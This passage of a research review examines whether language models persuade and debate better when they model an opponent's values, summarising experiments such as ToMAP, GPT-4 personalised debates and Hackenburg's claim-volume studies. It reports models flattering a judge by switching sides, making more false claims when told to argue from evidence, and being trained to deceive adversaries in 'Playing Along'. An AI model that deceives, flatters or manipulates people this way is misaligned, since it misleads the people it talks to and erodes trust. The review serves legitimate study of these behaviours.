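After training, the opponent model added 4.7 points. Han and colleagues also trained another copy of Qwen2.5-3B by reinforcement learning without the opponent model. It averaged 14.7, almost the same as the ToMAP persuader scored without the opponent model's information. General training in persuasion therefore accounts for most of the improvement over the original model, and using the opponent model accounts for the rest.

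The estimates of agreement seem to matter more than the list of objections. A persuader trained with only the objections averaged 11.9, less than one trained with no information about its opponent. Replacing the predictor's imperfect estimates with the persuadee's real answers raised the average only slightly, to 19.4.

The trained persuader also appealed more often to common ground, answered objections before the persuadee raised them, made more gradual concessions and relied less on rhetoric. In longer conversations of ten turns, it kept making progress after the persuader without an opponent model had stopped.

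How much of this carries over to other opponents is less clear. The researchers also tested two persuadees that had played no part in training, and repeated the whole procedure with a second persuader, Llama 3.2 3B. This table averages their results over three collections of topics:

| Persuader | Persuadee | Original model | Trained without opponent model | Trained with it (ToMAP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
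| Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | 8.4 | 14.7 | 19.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Llama 3.1 8B | 5.4 | 12.9 | 11.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Phi-4 | 21.5 | 16.2 | 22.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen2.5-7B | 10.1 | 19.0 | 23.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | 7.9 | 17.7 | 18.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Phi-4 | 19.2 | 28.6 | 30.4 |

For both persuaders, the opponent model added more than 4 points against Qwen2.5-7B. Against Llama 3.1 8B, it added about 1 point for one persuader and subtracted between 1 and 2 for the other. Against Phi-4, the Qwen persuader did hardly any better after ToMAP training than before any training. The attitude predictor had learned from Qwen2.5-7B's answers, so both it and the persuader may have adapted to that model's habits. A debater trained this way might need to practise against a variety of opponents.

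The score is also only the persuadee's report of its own attitude. Human experts who read 100 of the conversations inferred the same attitude in 78% of cases, so the reports are generally consistent with the conversations. But this agreement doesn't show that the persuadee would make different choices afterwards.

The opponent model in ToMAP also contains attitudes to particular claims rather than values. Attitudes may be enough for A to choose its next argument on the current topic, but A would learn little from them about what B will say on the next topic.

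### Why an informed model gains in one setting and not in another

Both o3 and Qwen3 had the other party's priorities in their prompts, but only o3 usually benefited from them. Differences between the models may explain some of this, but their tasks also differed. A persuader in MindGames can succeed with one message that matches the right facts to the target's preferences. It has nothing of its own to give up, and the target, a bot, doesn't make counter-offers. A negotiator has to hold back a concession until it can get something in return, and adjust to the other side's counter-offers.

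ToMAP's training addressed the simpler of these tasks by rewarding each turn separately, according to how far it moved the persuadee. The results are good evidence that training can teach a model to use an opponent model when it chooses its next argument, but much weaker evidence that it can teach a model to plan over several turns. Cosentino and colleagues recommend training on whole negotiations to teach this kind of planning, but they have not tested it.

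Judged debate falls between these two tasks. Much of A's work is picking the argument that best answers B's last one, which resembles ToMAP's task. But A may also benefit from securing a concession early and using it later, or from saving its best point until B can no longer respond. Those plans require the kind of coordination the negotiators lacked.

Only MindGames directly tests whether a model can elicit information from the other side. ToMAP's persuader gets its estimates from a classifier, and the car negotiators either received a list or inferred what they could from the other side's offers. Moore and colleagues suggest that o3 is good at calculating which disclosures will work but bad at eliciting the information it needs to do this. This weakness didn't show with human targets because they volunteered so much.

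An opposing debater would probably be less helpful than those people, since it may have a reason to hide its values. Debaters often can't question a judge at all. A developer could avoid this problem by having a separate program estimate B's values and put them in A's prompt, much as Han and colleagues did with attitudes.

All of these models are old by late-2026 standards, and no one appears to have published a repeat of the three experiments on a model released in 2026. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest later test of whether models use what they know. In it, six models had to bring about particular beliefs in simulated characters without talking to them. For instance, a model might have to make a character believe that an object was in the kitchen when it was really elsewhere. It could do this by showing the character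 the object in the kitchen, sending the character out and then moving the object.

GPT-5 succeeded in about 80% of the tasks and was the only model to do better than the human participants. Slater and colleagues also asked the models questions about stories in which characters formed the same beliefs. When the beliefs were false, Claude Sonnet 4.5's odds of bringing them about were about an eighth of its odds of answering questions about them correctly. For GPT-5, there was no clear difference between the two.

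The gap between what models know about others and how well they use it may therefore be shrinking, at least in simple settings. But the characters in Slater and colleagues' tasks had no values and only watched and followed directions, so the models never had to elicit a preference or answer an objection.

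## Do arguments fitted to the listener's values persuade more?

An opponent model is useful only if arguments fitted to the opponent's values persuade better than good general ones. If agent A's model of agent B includes a concern for poorer drivers, proposing a subsidy has to persuade B more than A's strongest evidence that limiters save lives does.

Most of the evidence comes from attempts to persuade the other participant in a conversation, usually a human. Debates in front of a judge need separate treatment.

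### Reframing an argument

Moral reframing, a term from research on political persuasion, is one way to fit an argument to its listeners. The speaker keeps the same position but supports it with values the listeners already hold. Vuyyuru and Jahanbakhsh describe an experiment by Voelkel and Willer in which conservatives and moderates gave more support to left-wing economic policies when the message appealed to patriotism, family or tradition. Feinberg and Willer found that people rarely argued this way unprompted, even for a cash prize, either because it didn't occur to them or because they didn't know how.

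Vuyyuru and Jahanbakhsh looked for a similar pattern in ordinary arguments on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. A poster who changes their mind awards a "delta" to the commenter who persuaded them. The researchers used exchanges from 2013 to 2015 between a poster and a single commenter.

Each person's profile recorded their expressed stance on Schwartz's 19 values. GPT-4o-mini read each contribution along with the conversation before it and marked every value as endorsed, opposed or not mentioned. A later endorsement or opposition replaced the earlier mark for that value, and a value that wasn't mentioned again kept its earlier mark.

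The misalignment between a poster and a commenter is

M = (1/n) × Σ |p_k − c_k|

where p_k and c_k are 1 if the poster and the commenter endorse value k and 0 if they oppose it. The sum covers only the n values that both have mentioned.

Suppose a poster opposes speed limiters on the grounds of freedom and equal treatment. A commenter replies that drivers' freedom is unimportant here, but that people in poorer areas deserve safe streets too. Of the two values they both mention, they agree on equal treatment and disagree on freedom, so M is 0.5. If the commenter later argues that slower traffic gives pedestrians more freedom, M falls to 0.

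The next table shows how three measures of distance relate to the odds of a delta. Each percentage is calculated from the published coefficients and gives the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase in distance.

| Measure | What it compares | Coefficient | Change in the odds of a delta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial misalignment | The post and the first reply | −0.10 (not significant) | −10% |
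| Cumulative misalignment | Everything the two wrote in the exchange | −0.38 | −32% |
| Baseline distance | The post and the values the commenter usually expresses elsewhere | −0.08 | −8% |

The baseline distance measures how far the values a commenter usually expresses are from the poster's. Commenters did slightly better when this distance was smaller, but debaters can't do much about it, since they seldom pick their opponents. Cumulative misalignment is more strongly associated with failure, and A might be able to influence it through its choice of words.

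But the alignment may be a result of persuasion instead of a cause. The final profiles include what the poster wrote late in the exchange, and a poster who is being persuaded may start to use the commenter's values. Sachdeva and van Nuenen found that language models' expressed values also converged much more when a debate ended in agreement. Successful exchanges were also longer, averaging 3.8 contributions compared with 2.6 in unsuccessful ones, which gave the two people more chances to mention the same values. Vuyyuru and Jahanbakhsh did not adjust for length, because a longer conversation may be part of how alignment develops.

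The best persuaders, commenters who had earned at least three deltas, were no closer to their posters' values on average than commenters who had earned none, and they departed no further from their own usual values. They had simply taken part in more exchanges. If reframing helped on this forum, it probably involved emphasising values that the commenter already shared with the poster.

### Debating people with and without their personal details

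In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) chose at random which debaters received information about the listener, so that they could isolate its effect on persuasion. They ran 600 short debates with 900 participants. Each participant debated either another person or GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, on a question such as whether students should wear school uniforms. They also assigned the sides at random. Both debaters gave an opening, a rebuttal and a conclusion, and participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

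In half the conditions, the opponent also received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. GPT-4 was prompted to use these details to make its arguments more convincing.

The researchers estimated the odds that a participant would finish closer to the opponent's side, and compared them with the odds in debates between two people who had no such information. The last column converts the odds into the chance that this kind of debater would be more persuasive than an uninformed person, excluding ties. Salvi and colleagues report the 64%, which equals 1.812/(1 + 1.812), and the other two percentages follow from the same formula.

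| Opponent | Change in odds | 95% confidence interval | Chance of being more persuasive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person with personal details | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% | 46% |
| GPT-4 without them | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% | 55% |
| GPT-4 with them | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% | 64% |

Only the last row differs significantly from the human baseline. In that row, GPT-4 with the details persuaded better than a person without them, so the difference could come from the model, the details or both. Measuring the effect of the details alone requires comparing GPT-4 with them to GPT-4 without them.

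The original article reported that this difference was also significant (p = 0.04). In *Author Correction* (September 2026), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues traced that result to a calculation error. Personal details raised the odds by 48.7%, but the confidence interval runs from −2.9% to +127.6% and the correct p-value is 0.07. The experiment is therefore compatible with either a large benefit from personal details or none.

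The details were also a poor substitute for values, because GPT-4 would have had to guess from someone's age and party whether they cared more about freedom or fairness. On Salvi and colleagues' measures of style and tone, its writing looked much the same with the details as without them.

Other experiments have found clearer benefits. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) found that messages ChatGPT had matched to a reader's psychological profile were more influential than unmatched ones. In the MindGames experiments, o3 also persuaded more people when it was shown their values, although the samples were small.

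### Knowing the listener against knowing the facts

The largest test of personalisation found a real but very small benefit. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 19 language models talked to 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. Each participant rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Compared with a control group, conversations moved opinions an average of 9.4 points towards the model's side.

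The researchers gave the models information about their listeners in three ways. First, they put the listener's rating and written explanation of it into the model's prompt. Second, they trained models on earlier conversations, about half of which came with the rating, the explanation and nine other items, including age, party and ideology. Third, they had a model write at least 12 possible replies, and a separate program with the same information picked the one it predicted would persuade that listener most.

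Across the three methods, personalisation added 0.43 points (confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no single method added more than 1 point. The first method's result is the least promising for A, because those models were given the listener's reasons for the view, in the listener's own words, which is more than A usually knows about B.

Hackenburg and colleagues also gave the models different instructions on how to persuade. A basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible produced a shift of 8.34 points, and an instruction to focus on facts and evidence produced a shift of 10.60 points. Moral reframing did significantly worse than the basic instruction. So did deep canvassing, in which the persuader draws out the listener's views before arguing.

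The reframing result does not prove that appeals to values fail. The instruction told models to appeal to the listener's core moral values but did not supply a measured list of those values, so a model may have guessed wrong. Appeals to values may also have displaced facts. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o followed the instruction about evidence, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions. In a fairer test, the model would be given the listener's values, and the number of facts would stay the same.

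Hackenburg and colleagues compared instructions and estimated that each extra checkable claim in a conversation was associated with an additional 0.30-point shift in opinion. If the claims caused the shift, personalisation had about the same effect as adding one or two claims.

The results from GPT-4 and from this larger study may be less contradictory than they look. The interval in the corrected GPT-4 comparison includes a very small benefit. GPT-4 was also limited to one or two sentences at each stage, so it could not win by presenting many facts. Knowing the listener might matter more when arguments must be short, but neither experiment tested this directly.

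### Why more claims might persuade

A second large study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared language models with 56 elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, who had paid time to prepare. The debaters moved listeners' opinions by 8.3 points, and the models moved them by 4.6 points more. The models also wrote longer messages, at about 294 words each compared with 54 for the debaters.

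In a follow-up, the researchers made a model write at roughly the debaters' length and speed. Its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and it was no more persuasive than coached debaters. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how far opinions moved. This is strong evidence that the volume of information matters, though limiting the model changed the length and speed of its writing as well as the number of claims.

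In 71% of conversations, the human persuaders said they had relied more on stories, their partner's values or careful listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-led ones. Because the comparison groups these strategies together, it does not show the effect of appeals to values alone.

Hackenburg and colleagues offer three possible explanations for why making more claims persuades more. Each claim may persuade a little, a long list may make a case look strong regardless of its content, or more claims may raise the chance that the listener finds one convincing. If the last explanation is right, making many claims can substitute for modelling the opponent. A persuader with room for 37 claims can mention road deaths, insurance, noise and subsidies, and one of them may suit B. A debater with 200 words has to choose among them, so an accurate model of B would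 be more useful to it. Two language models under the same word limit also write equally fast, so neither has the advantage in volume that the models had over people.

The models were less accurate when they made more claims. In the 2025 study, 62% of the claims by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate when it followed the instruction about evidence, compared with 78% under other instructions. In one set of results, GPT-4.5's accuracy fell similarly, from 70% to 56%. The false claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a Llama model to invent information, it made more inaccurate claims but was not significantly more persuasive.

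Listeners in the 2026 study were poor at noticing the errors. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with the listener's sense that the persuader had made things up, and accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. But no opponent was present to challenge the claims. In a debate, B could check A's figures and point out the false ones, which would make it riskier for A to make many weak claims.

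Most of the persuasion also wore off. In a follow-up five to ten months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

### When the other side is a language model

These results may not carry over to B, because language models differ greatly in how easily they change their answers. In *Moral Persuasion in Large Language Models* (Huang, Pi and Mougan, 2024), models tried to change each other's decisions in 100 moral dilemmas with no clearly right answer. The eight models differed much more in how easily they were persuaded than in how well they persuaded others. The two most easily persuaded, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B, changed their decisions in almost half of the dilemmas.

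Persuasion had little effect when one option was clearly better. A conversation with Llama 3.1 70B changed Claude 3 Haiku's probability of choosing an action by an average of 0.49 in ambiguous dilemmas, but only 0.06 in clear ones.

All of these models are old, and the persuaders did not tailor their arguments to known values. Han and colleagues came closer to such tailoring with ToMAP, but their opponent model helped a lot against one listener and little or not at all against others. A may therefore gain more from knowing which language model B is, and whether that model tends to concede, than from knowing how B ranks liberty and fairness.

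### When the listener is a judge

In a judged debate, the judge's values determine which arguments succeed, as in Giovannelli and Kent's debates about free will. Debater A therefore gains nothing directly by satisfying its opponent, B.

Suppose B puts liberty first and the judge puts fairness first. Letting drivers override the limiter would answer B's deepest objection, but it would do little to persuade a judge worried about cost. A should propose the subsidy, even if B doesn't care about it.

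Knowing B's values still helps A prepare for objections, but A's replies should suit the judge. For example, if A expects B to object that drivers would lose freedom, it can argue that people too poor to own a car face the danger from speeding without enjoying that freedom. A can also point out contradictions in B's position, such as defending liberty for drivers after supporting compulsory helmets for cyclists elsewhere. The judge may then discount B's appeal to liberty, even if B doesn't give it up.

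One experiment gives a rough idea of how much it helps a debater to know its opponent's argument before replying. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, ran debates between o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as judge. In one version the debaters took turns, so the second could read the first's argument before writing its own. In five of the six pairings, the second debater won significantly more than half of the debates. Part of this advantage probably came from having the last word, which a debater can't get by predicting what its opponent will say.

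### Debaters that choose the judge's side

Carro and colleagues tested whether debaters follow their own beliefs or the judge's. They began with 300 moral and other subjective questions, such as whether a scientist should continue a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction. Each model answered every question five times, and the researchers treated its most common answer as its prior belief. They kept the 145 questions that all four models answered consistently when the wording changed.

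Before a debate, each of four models chose which side to defend. The prompt told the model to convince the judge and described the judge as likely to disagree with the model's prior belief. For example, if a model had put duty above retribution, the prompt described a vindictive judge who favoured vigilante justice. All four models often abandoned their earlier answer for the side that suited the judge. When the prompt did not describe the judge, they rarely switched.

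Carro and colleagues interpret this as sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. But the models were told to win, and choosing the judge's side is a sensible way to do that. Their choices show that they could work out what a judge would favour from a description of that judge, and that they prioritised winning over consistency with their earlier answers.

If B also adapts its arguments to the judge, B's own values become harder to infer and less useful to A. A remark about fairness may reflect the judge's concerns instead of B's. A might then predict B's next argument better from a description of the judge than from B's past behaviour.

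The experiment cannot show whether fitting arguments to the judge wins debates, because only the debaters' prompts included the description of the judge. The judge that decided the outcome did not receive this description and had instructions to be objective.

### Arguing for what one believes

The same debates suggest that a debater's own beliefs affect its chances. Carro and colleagues rated the models with the Elo system, best known from chess. It estimates the probability that debater 1 beats debater 2 as

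P = 1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

where E₁ and E₂ are their ratings. When the debaters wrote simultaneously, o3 had the highest rating, 110.7, and Gemini 2.0 Flash the lowest, −88.3. The formula gives o3 about a 76% chance of winning against Gemini.

The researchers then rated each model as if it were two debaters, one arguing for its prior belief and the other against it. All four models had higher ratings when they argued for what they believed. Carro and colleagues take this as support for the idea that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

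The judge's own opinions may also explain this result. When the judge considered the same question repeatedly, with different debaters, it favoured the same side about 85% of the time. The judge and the debaters are all commercial language models and may share many moral views. On a question such as whether a judge should accept a bribe, a model that argues for its belief is probably also defending the side that the debate's judge already prefers and that is easier to defend. To rule this out, researchers would need to compare debates in which the judge shares the debater's belief with debates in which it does not.

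A separate test gave a seemingly contradictory result. GPT-5-chat judged pairs of arguments that the same model had written on the same question, one for that model's prior belief and one against. It rated those against the belief as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence.

Carro and colleagues suggest that arguing against a belief may require more elaborate reasoning, as lying does in people, although they doubt how far the comparison applies to language models. The two tests also measured different things, since the debate judge decided which answer was right, whereas GPT-5-chat compared the quality of two arguments. A debater with the less plausible side may have to explain more and cite more evidence, but may still lose the debate.

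Models arguing against their own beliefs also tended to attack the opponent more. If A knows that B is arguing against its own belief, A can expect more evidence and more direct attacks. A should not take either as a sign that B cares about the side it is defending.

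## What happens when the opponent model is wrong?

Agent A can weaken its case by fitting an argument to values that agent B doesn't hold. If B doesn't care about the cost of speed limiters, offering to subsidise them wastes A's turn, and B may later quote the offer as an admission that limiters are expensive.

These five errors are especially likely in a debate:

| Error | Example | Sign |
|---|---|---|
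| The true ranking is not among A's hypotheses | B cares about both liberty and fairness, but A considers only one at a time | B's remarks keep surprising A, whichever hypothesis A favours |
| A reads an assigned side as a conviction | B appeals to liberty only because its instructions tell it to oppose limiters | A answers the objection and B switches to an unrelated one |
| A projects its own values | A cares most about cost and assumes that B does too | A's estimate of B changes when A's own priorities change |
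| A group label stands in for the individual | A assumes that B values autonomy because other copies of the same model do | A's estimate is the same for every debater with that label, whatever it says |
| A never revises an early guess | A decides after B's opening that B cares about cost | A's replies make sense only if the first guess still holds |

The earlier example of Bayes' rule showed that a missing hypothesis is hard to notice. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017), a survey, points out that all the probability can settle on one model of another agent even though that model is badly wrong. An alternative is to test the model's predictions and reject the model if they fail.

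Suppose A is nearly certain that B puts fairness first. It expects B to mention poorer drivers in each of its next four replies with probability 0.8, but B does so only once. If A were right and the replies were independent, the chance of one mention or none would be

0.2⁴ + 4 × 0.8 × 0.2³ ≈ 0.027

A should therefore look for a new explanation, even if its other hypotheses are worse at predicting B's replies. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) proposes a similar check, in which agents bet on what others will do next and an external monitor compares the bets with what happens. A short debate offers few predictions to test, so the check will detect only large errors.

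Without such a test, A can get stuck. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (2015) describes how an agent with the wrong set of hypotheses can repeat the same cycle forever while still believing that it is acting correctly. A might offer one subsidy after another and take each refusal as a complaint about the amount.

Mistaking an assigned side for a conviction resembles the fundamental attribution error, the human tendency to explain behaviour by character and overlook the situation. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) lists a 1967 experiment by Jones and Harris among the standard ways of measuring it. Participants read political essays and tended to think the writers believed what they had written, even when they knew the writers had not chosen their side. To avoid the same mistake, A should not treat B's appeal to liberty as sincere until B gives something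 up for it.

### Projecting one's own values

The clearest evidence of projection comes from negotiation. In *Mind or Message?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) had language models negotiate 160 deals, each over five issues. Each side had its own hidden weights for the issues, which the researchers knew. They then asked a model to name one negotiator's top priority from the finished transcript. They changed that model's own payoffs while keeping the transcript the same.

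| Reader's own payoffs | Top priority identified correctly |
|---|---|
| Matched the negotiator's | 66.6% |
| Inverse of the negotiator's | 51.6% |
| Control condition | 53.8% |
| Random guessing | 20% |

The reader's own payoffs carried no information about the negotiator, so a perfect reader would have given the same answer whatever they were. Yet changing those payoffs changed accuracy by 15 percentage points, while rewriting the negotiator's messages in a more assertive or more accommodating tone changed it by only 5.3 points. These results come from a single reader model, and other models may project their own payoffs onto the negotiator more or less than this one did.

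Projection is a particular risk when A and B are copies of one model. Because they share training, A's own priorities are a reasonable first guess about B's, and the guess will often look like an understanding of B. But if a developer has told B to put liberty first, A may still read its own concern for cost into B's words. Tests that use only matched copies would miss this error, which is why Li and colleagues recommend reporting accuracy separately for parties with similar and opposed preferences.

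Having a separate copy of A read the transcript may not solve the problem. In the control condition, a reader that had taken no part in the negotiation was not significantly more accurate than the negotiators, who scored 51.2%, but that reader still had a stake of its own. It might be better to keep A's priorities out of the reader's prompt, or to make A commit to an estimate of B before it learns its own brief. Li and colleagues suggest remedies of this kind but have not tested them.

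The negotiators also failed to notice where they agreed. Both sides wanted the same outcome on one of the five issues, but 76.6% of their deals missed the best option for it, about the same share as if they had picked acceptable deals at random. A debater with this weakness might spend a whole turn defending road safety against an opponent who never questioned it.

### Labels and first guesses

A can use a label to decide what to ask about, but not to infer the answer. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) studied an assistant that learned from conversations with many simulated users. Human participants preferred its personalised replies in 62% of comparisons. The study concludes that an assistant can learn common preferences this way, but not exactly how each person wants them applied.

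For a language-model opponent, the label might be the model's name. GPT-4.1 often appealed to autonomy in Sachdeva and van Nuenen's debates, so autonomy is a sensible first guess for another GPT-4.1 debater. But an instruction in the new debater's prompt, or just a different debate format, could make the guess wrong.

A first guess can also be right and then go out of date. *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026), a benchmark for assistants whose users may change their preferences, calls this error "staleness". A stale reply acts on the old preference without mentioning it, so the mistake is easy to miss. The benchmark also includes the opposite error, in which the assistant behaves as though the user has changed position when they have not. A would make that mistake if it took one tactical concession from B as a change in B's values. Stating the assumption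 ("if your main concern is cost, then...") lets B correct either error.

### When a fitted argument is worth the risk

Whether A should act on an uncertain estimate depends on how much it loses by being wrong. Suppose a fitted argument succeeds 60% of the time if A has read B correctly and 20% of the time if it hasn't, while a good general argument succeeds 35% of the time. These numbers are illustrative. If p is the probability that A's estimate is right, the fitted argument succeeds with probability

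0.6p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.4p

This exceeds 0.35 only when p is above 0.375. A should therefore use the general argument unless it is more than 37.5% confident.

In the earlier worked example, after two of B's remarks, A estimated a probability of 0.39 (0.387 before rounding) that B puts fairness first. Proposing a subsidy would then succeed 35.5% of the time, less than half a percentage point more than the general argument, so A would gain almost nothing from modelling B.

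Overconfidence turns the small gain into a loss. If A estimates that its opponent model is right 60% of the time, it predicts that the fitted argument will succeed 44% of the time. But if the opponent model is right only 30% of the time, the argument succeeds 32% of the time, and A would have done better to ignore the opponent model.

The confidence threshold also depends on how often each argument succeeds. If a misplaced subsidy offer still succeeded 30% of the time, A would need only about 17% confidence. If instead A had a stronger general argument that succeeded 45% of the time, it would need 62.5%.

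Experiments with AI assistants show that fitting an answer to the wrong preferences can cost more than it gains. In Li, Bose and colleagues (2025), in *PrefDisco*, 21 models answered questions for simulated users who had hidden preferences about explanations, such as how much jargon to use. The models could ask up to five questions before answering. The researchers scored each model on each of ten sets of questions:

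score = 100 × (fitted − general) / (informed − general)

Here "general" is how well the model's answers suited the users when it didn't try to personalise them, "fitted" is how well they did after it asked its questions, and "informed" is how well they did when it received the full list of preferences. A score of 100 means that asking questions worked as well as having the full list, and a negative score means that the general answers suited the users better than the fitted ones. The score was negative in 61 of the 210 combinations of model and question set, or 29%.

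Even correct information about the user's preferences made the models less accurate. They gave the right answer 65.2% of the time when they ignored the preferences, 61.8% when they had the full list and 60.1% when they had to discover them. Most of the loss was in mathematics and logic, while accuracy on some social questions improved. Preferences about explanations aren't values, but a debater might similarly weaken its reasoning while trying to suit its opponent.

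### Do debaters know how sure to be?

A can apply the 37.5% rule only if its confidence is a good guide to how often it is right. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) tested a related kind of confidence in 60 policy debates among ten models. After each of three speeches, every debater privately stated its chance of winning.

The debaters' average confidence that they would win rose from 72.9% after the opening speeches, which each side wrote without seeing the other's, to 83.3% after the last. In 61.7% of debates, both sides ended up claiming at least a 75% chance of winning. Only one side can win, so the two chances should add up to 100%, and at least one debater in each of these pairs was badly overconfident. Confidence also rose when models debated copies of themselves. Even when the prompt told them that their chance was exactly 50%, the average rose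 from 50% to 57.1%.

These results show that the debaters did not become less confident as they read the case against them, but not that they misread their opponents' values. A debater could know exactly what its opponent cares about and still overrate its own speech or misjudge what would convince the judge. The debates also can't show how overconfident any one debater was, because the AI judges disagreed with each other and sometimes gave different verdicts on the same debate.

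The negotiation transcripts provide more direct evidence about opponent models, because the reader also gave its confidence. Across conditions, it named the top priority correctly about 54% of the time, and its average confidence was close to that, at about 53%. However, its confidence barely separated correct readings from incorrect ones, averaging 53.7% when it was right and 52.0% when it was wrong. A debater like this would gain little from a rule to fit its arguments to its opponent only when it is confident.

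Prasad and Nguyen found a prompt that reduced overconfidence. When debaters had to consider why their opponent could win as well as why they themselves would, their confidence rose by about 3 points during the debate, compared with 10 or 11 in most of the other versions. Their confidence still began at 67%, so the prompt mainly limited the later increase.

### Acting on explicit beliefs

A debater might use its opponent model better if a separate program kept the probabilities and showed them to it. Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games*, tried this in Werewolf, a game in which three hidden werewolves try to outlast six other players. Copies of one DeepSeek model played every role. The program estimated the probability b that each player had a particular role, and updated it after claims, votes and deaths:

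logit(new b) = logit(old b) + w × d × c

The logit of b is ln(b/(1 − b)), which lets evidence add up while b stays between 0 and 1. The weight w depends on the kind of event, d is the direction of the evidence, and c is the credibility of its source. Suppose a player has a 0.30 probability of being a werewolf, and someone accuses them. With w and d both 1, the probability rises to 0.41 if the accuser's credibility is 0.5, but only to 0.32 if it is 0.1.

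The researchers ran 200 pairs of games with matching random seeds. When the players could see the program's estimates, the side without werewolves won 39% of games, compared with 20.5% when they could not. Witches, who can poison one player, also became more careful. Without the estimates, they poisoned someone in 29 games, and in 22 of them the victim was on their own side. With the estimates, they used the poison in 11 games and made that mistake in 4.

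Other results make it uncertain whether better beliefs led to better decisions. The players' choices matched the program's top suggestion only about 21% of the time. The werewolves' opponents won 31.3% of games when only the werewolves saw the estimates, but 25.3% when only the opponents saw them. One would expect the reverse if the estimates mainly helped whoever had them.

Gao and colleagues therefore leave the cause open. The players without estimates had a prompt designed to include beliefs but with the beliefs removed, which may have put them at a disadvantage. Giving players shuffled estimates would show whether the content of the estimates mattered, but the researchers have not yet run that test.

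A more forceful prompt, written to test whether players should follow the estimates more strictly, raised agreement with the top suggestion from 25% to 28%. The win rate of the side without werewolves fell from 41.2% to 36.2%, a difference that could be due to chance. Following the estimates more strictly may not have helped because the program often rated its top suspect barely more suspicious than the next. Similarly, a debater has no good reason to build its case around its leading hypothesis about an opponent's values when that hypothesis is barely more likely than the next.

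### An opponent that wants to be misread

B may also mislead A on purpose, for instance by complaining about cost so that A prepares the wrong reply. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Along*, trained models to mislead in a similar way to protect private information. An adversary tries to extract a fact, and the defender has to leave the adversary confident in a false answer. In the harder cases, the adversary already has some of the true information, so a careless lie will expose the defender.

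The defender was Qwen3-14B, a model with about 14 billion parameters. The researchers trained it with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for fooling the adversary, for correctly estimating what the adversary already knew, or for both.

| Defender | Adversary fooled in harder cases | Adversary's knowledge estimated correctly in all cases |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, prompted only | 13% | 36% |
| Trained to fool | 34% | 49% |
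| Trained to estimate knowledge | 41% | 53% |
| Trained to do both | 42% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4, prompted only | 27% | 50% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, prompted only | 34% | 49% |

Training the defender only to understand its adversary made it about three times as good at deceiving that adversary. Across several defenders and adversaries, the two abilities had an average correlation of 0.92. If debaters are similar, the opponents that understand A best will also be the best at misleading A about themselves.

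Checking its picture of B for consistency is not enough to protect A. The successful defenders kept their stories consistent with the information the adversary already had, and at the end of each of those conversations the adversary judged that it had succeeded. A's confidence in its reading of B is therefore weak evidence that the reading is correct whenever B could gain by misleading A.

Making the adversary more suspicious did not reliably help it either. Xiao and colleagues conclude that stronger adversaries were harder to fool, and the success rate of the defender trained on both goals did fall from 42% to 31% against an adversary that asked the same question in several ways. But the success rate of the defender trained only to fool rose from 34% to 41% against an adversary that had received hints about such tactics, and to 46% against one that also pretended to know more than it did.

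A debater has one protection that these adversaries lacked, because an opponent that fakes a value can damage its own case by keeping up the pretense. If B pretends to care about cost and A offers a full subsidy, B has to soften its opposition or find a new objection in front of the judge. A should therefore trust B's choices more when they weaken B's case. It is also harder for B to stage evidence from outside the debate, such as remarks it made when it had no side to defend.

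### Limiting the damage

Asking a question can be worth much more than acting on the current estimate. Take the earlier question about cycle helmets. There was about a 33% chance that B would object to the cost, which would raise A's estimate for fairness to 0.82. The fitted argument would then succeed 53% of the time. If B did not object, A would use the general argument, which succeeds 35% of the time. The overall chance of success is

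0.33 × 0.53 + 0.67 × 0.35 ≈ 0.41

This compares with 35.5% if A proposes the subsidy straight away. The calculation assumes that A loses nothing by asking the question and that B answers honestly.

Models tend to ask too few questions. In the PrefDisco experiment, they asked on average only about 1.5 of the five questions they were allowed, and models that asked more usually gave answers that suited the user better. But making them ask a fixed number of questions helped only with social reasoning, and it made their answers to mathematical and scientific questions suit users less well. What they ask also matters. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) trained a small Llama model on the records of a program that chose informative questions and updated its beliefs by Bayes' rule. The trained model correctly worked out 97.4% of hidden circuits, compared with 39.8% for the best language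 model previously reported on that test. This is evidence that models can learn to ask well, but not that they can question a hostile debater, who may mislead them in ways a circuit does not.

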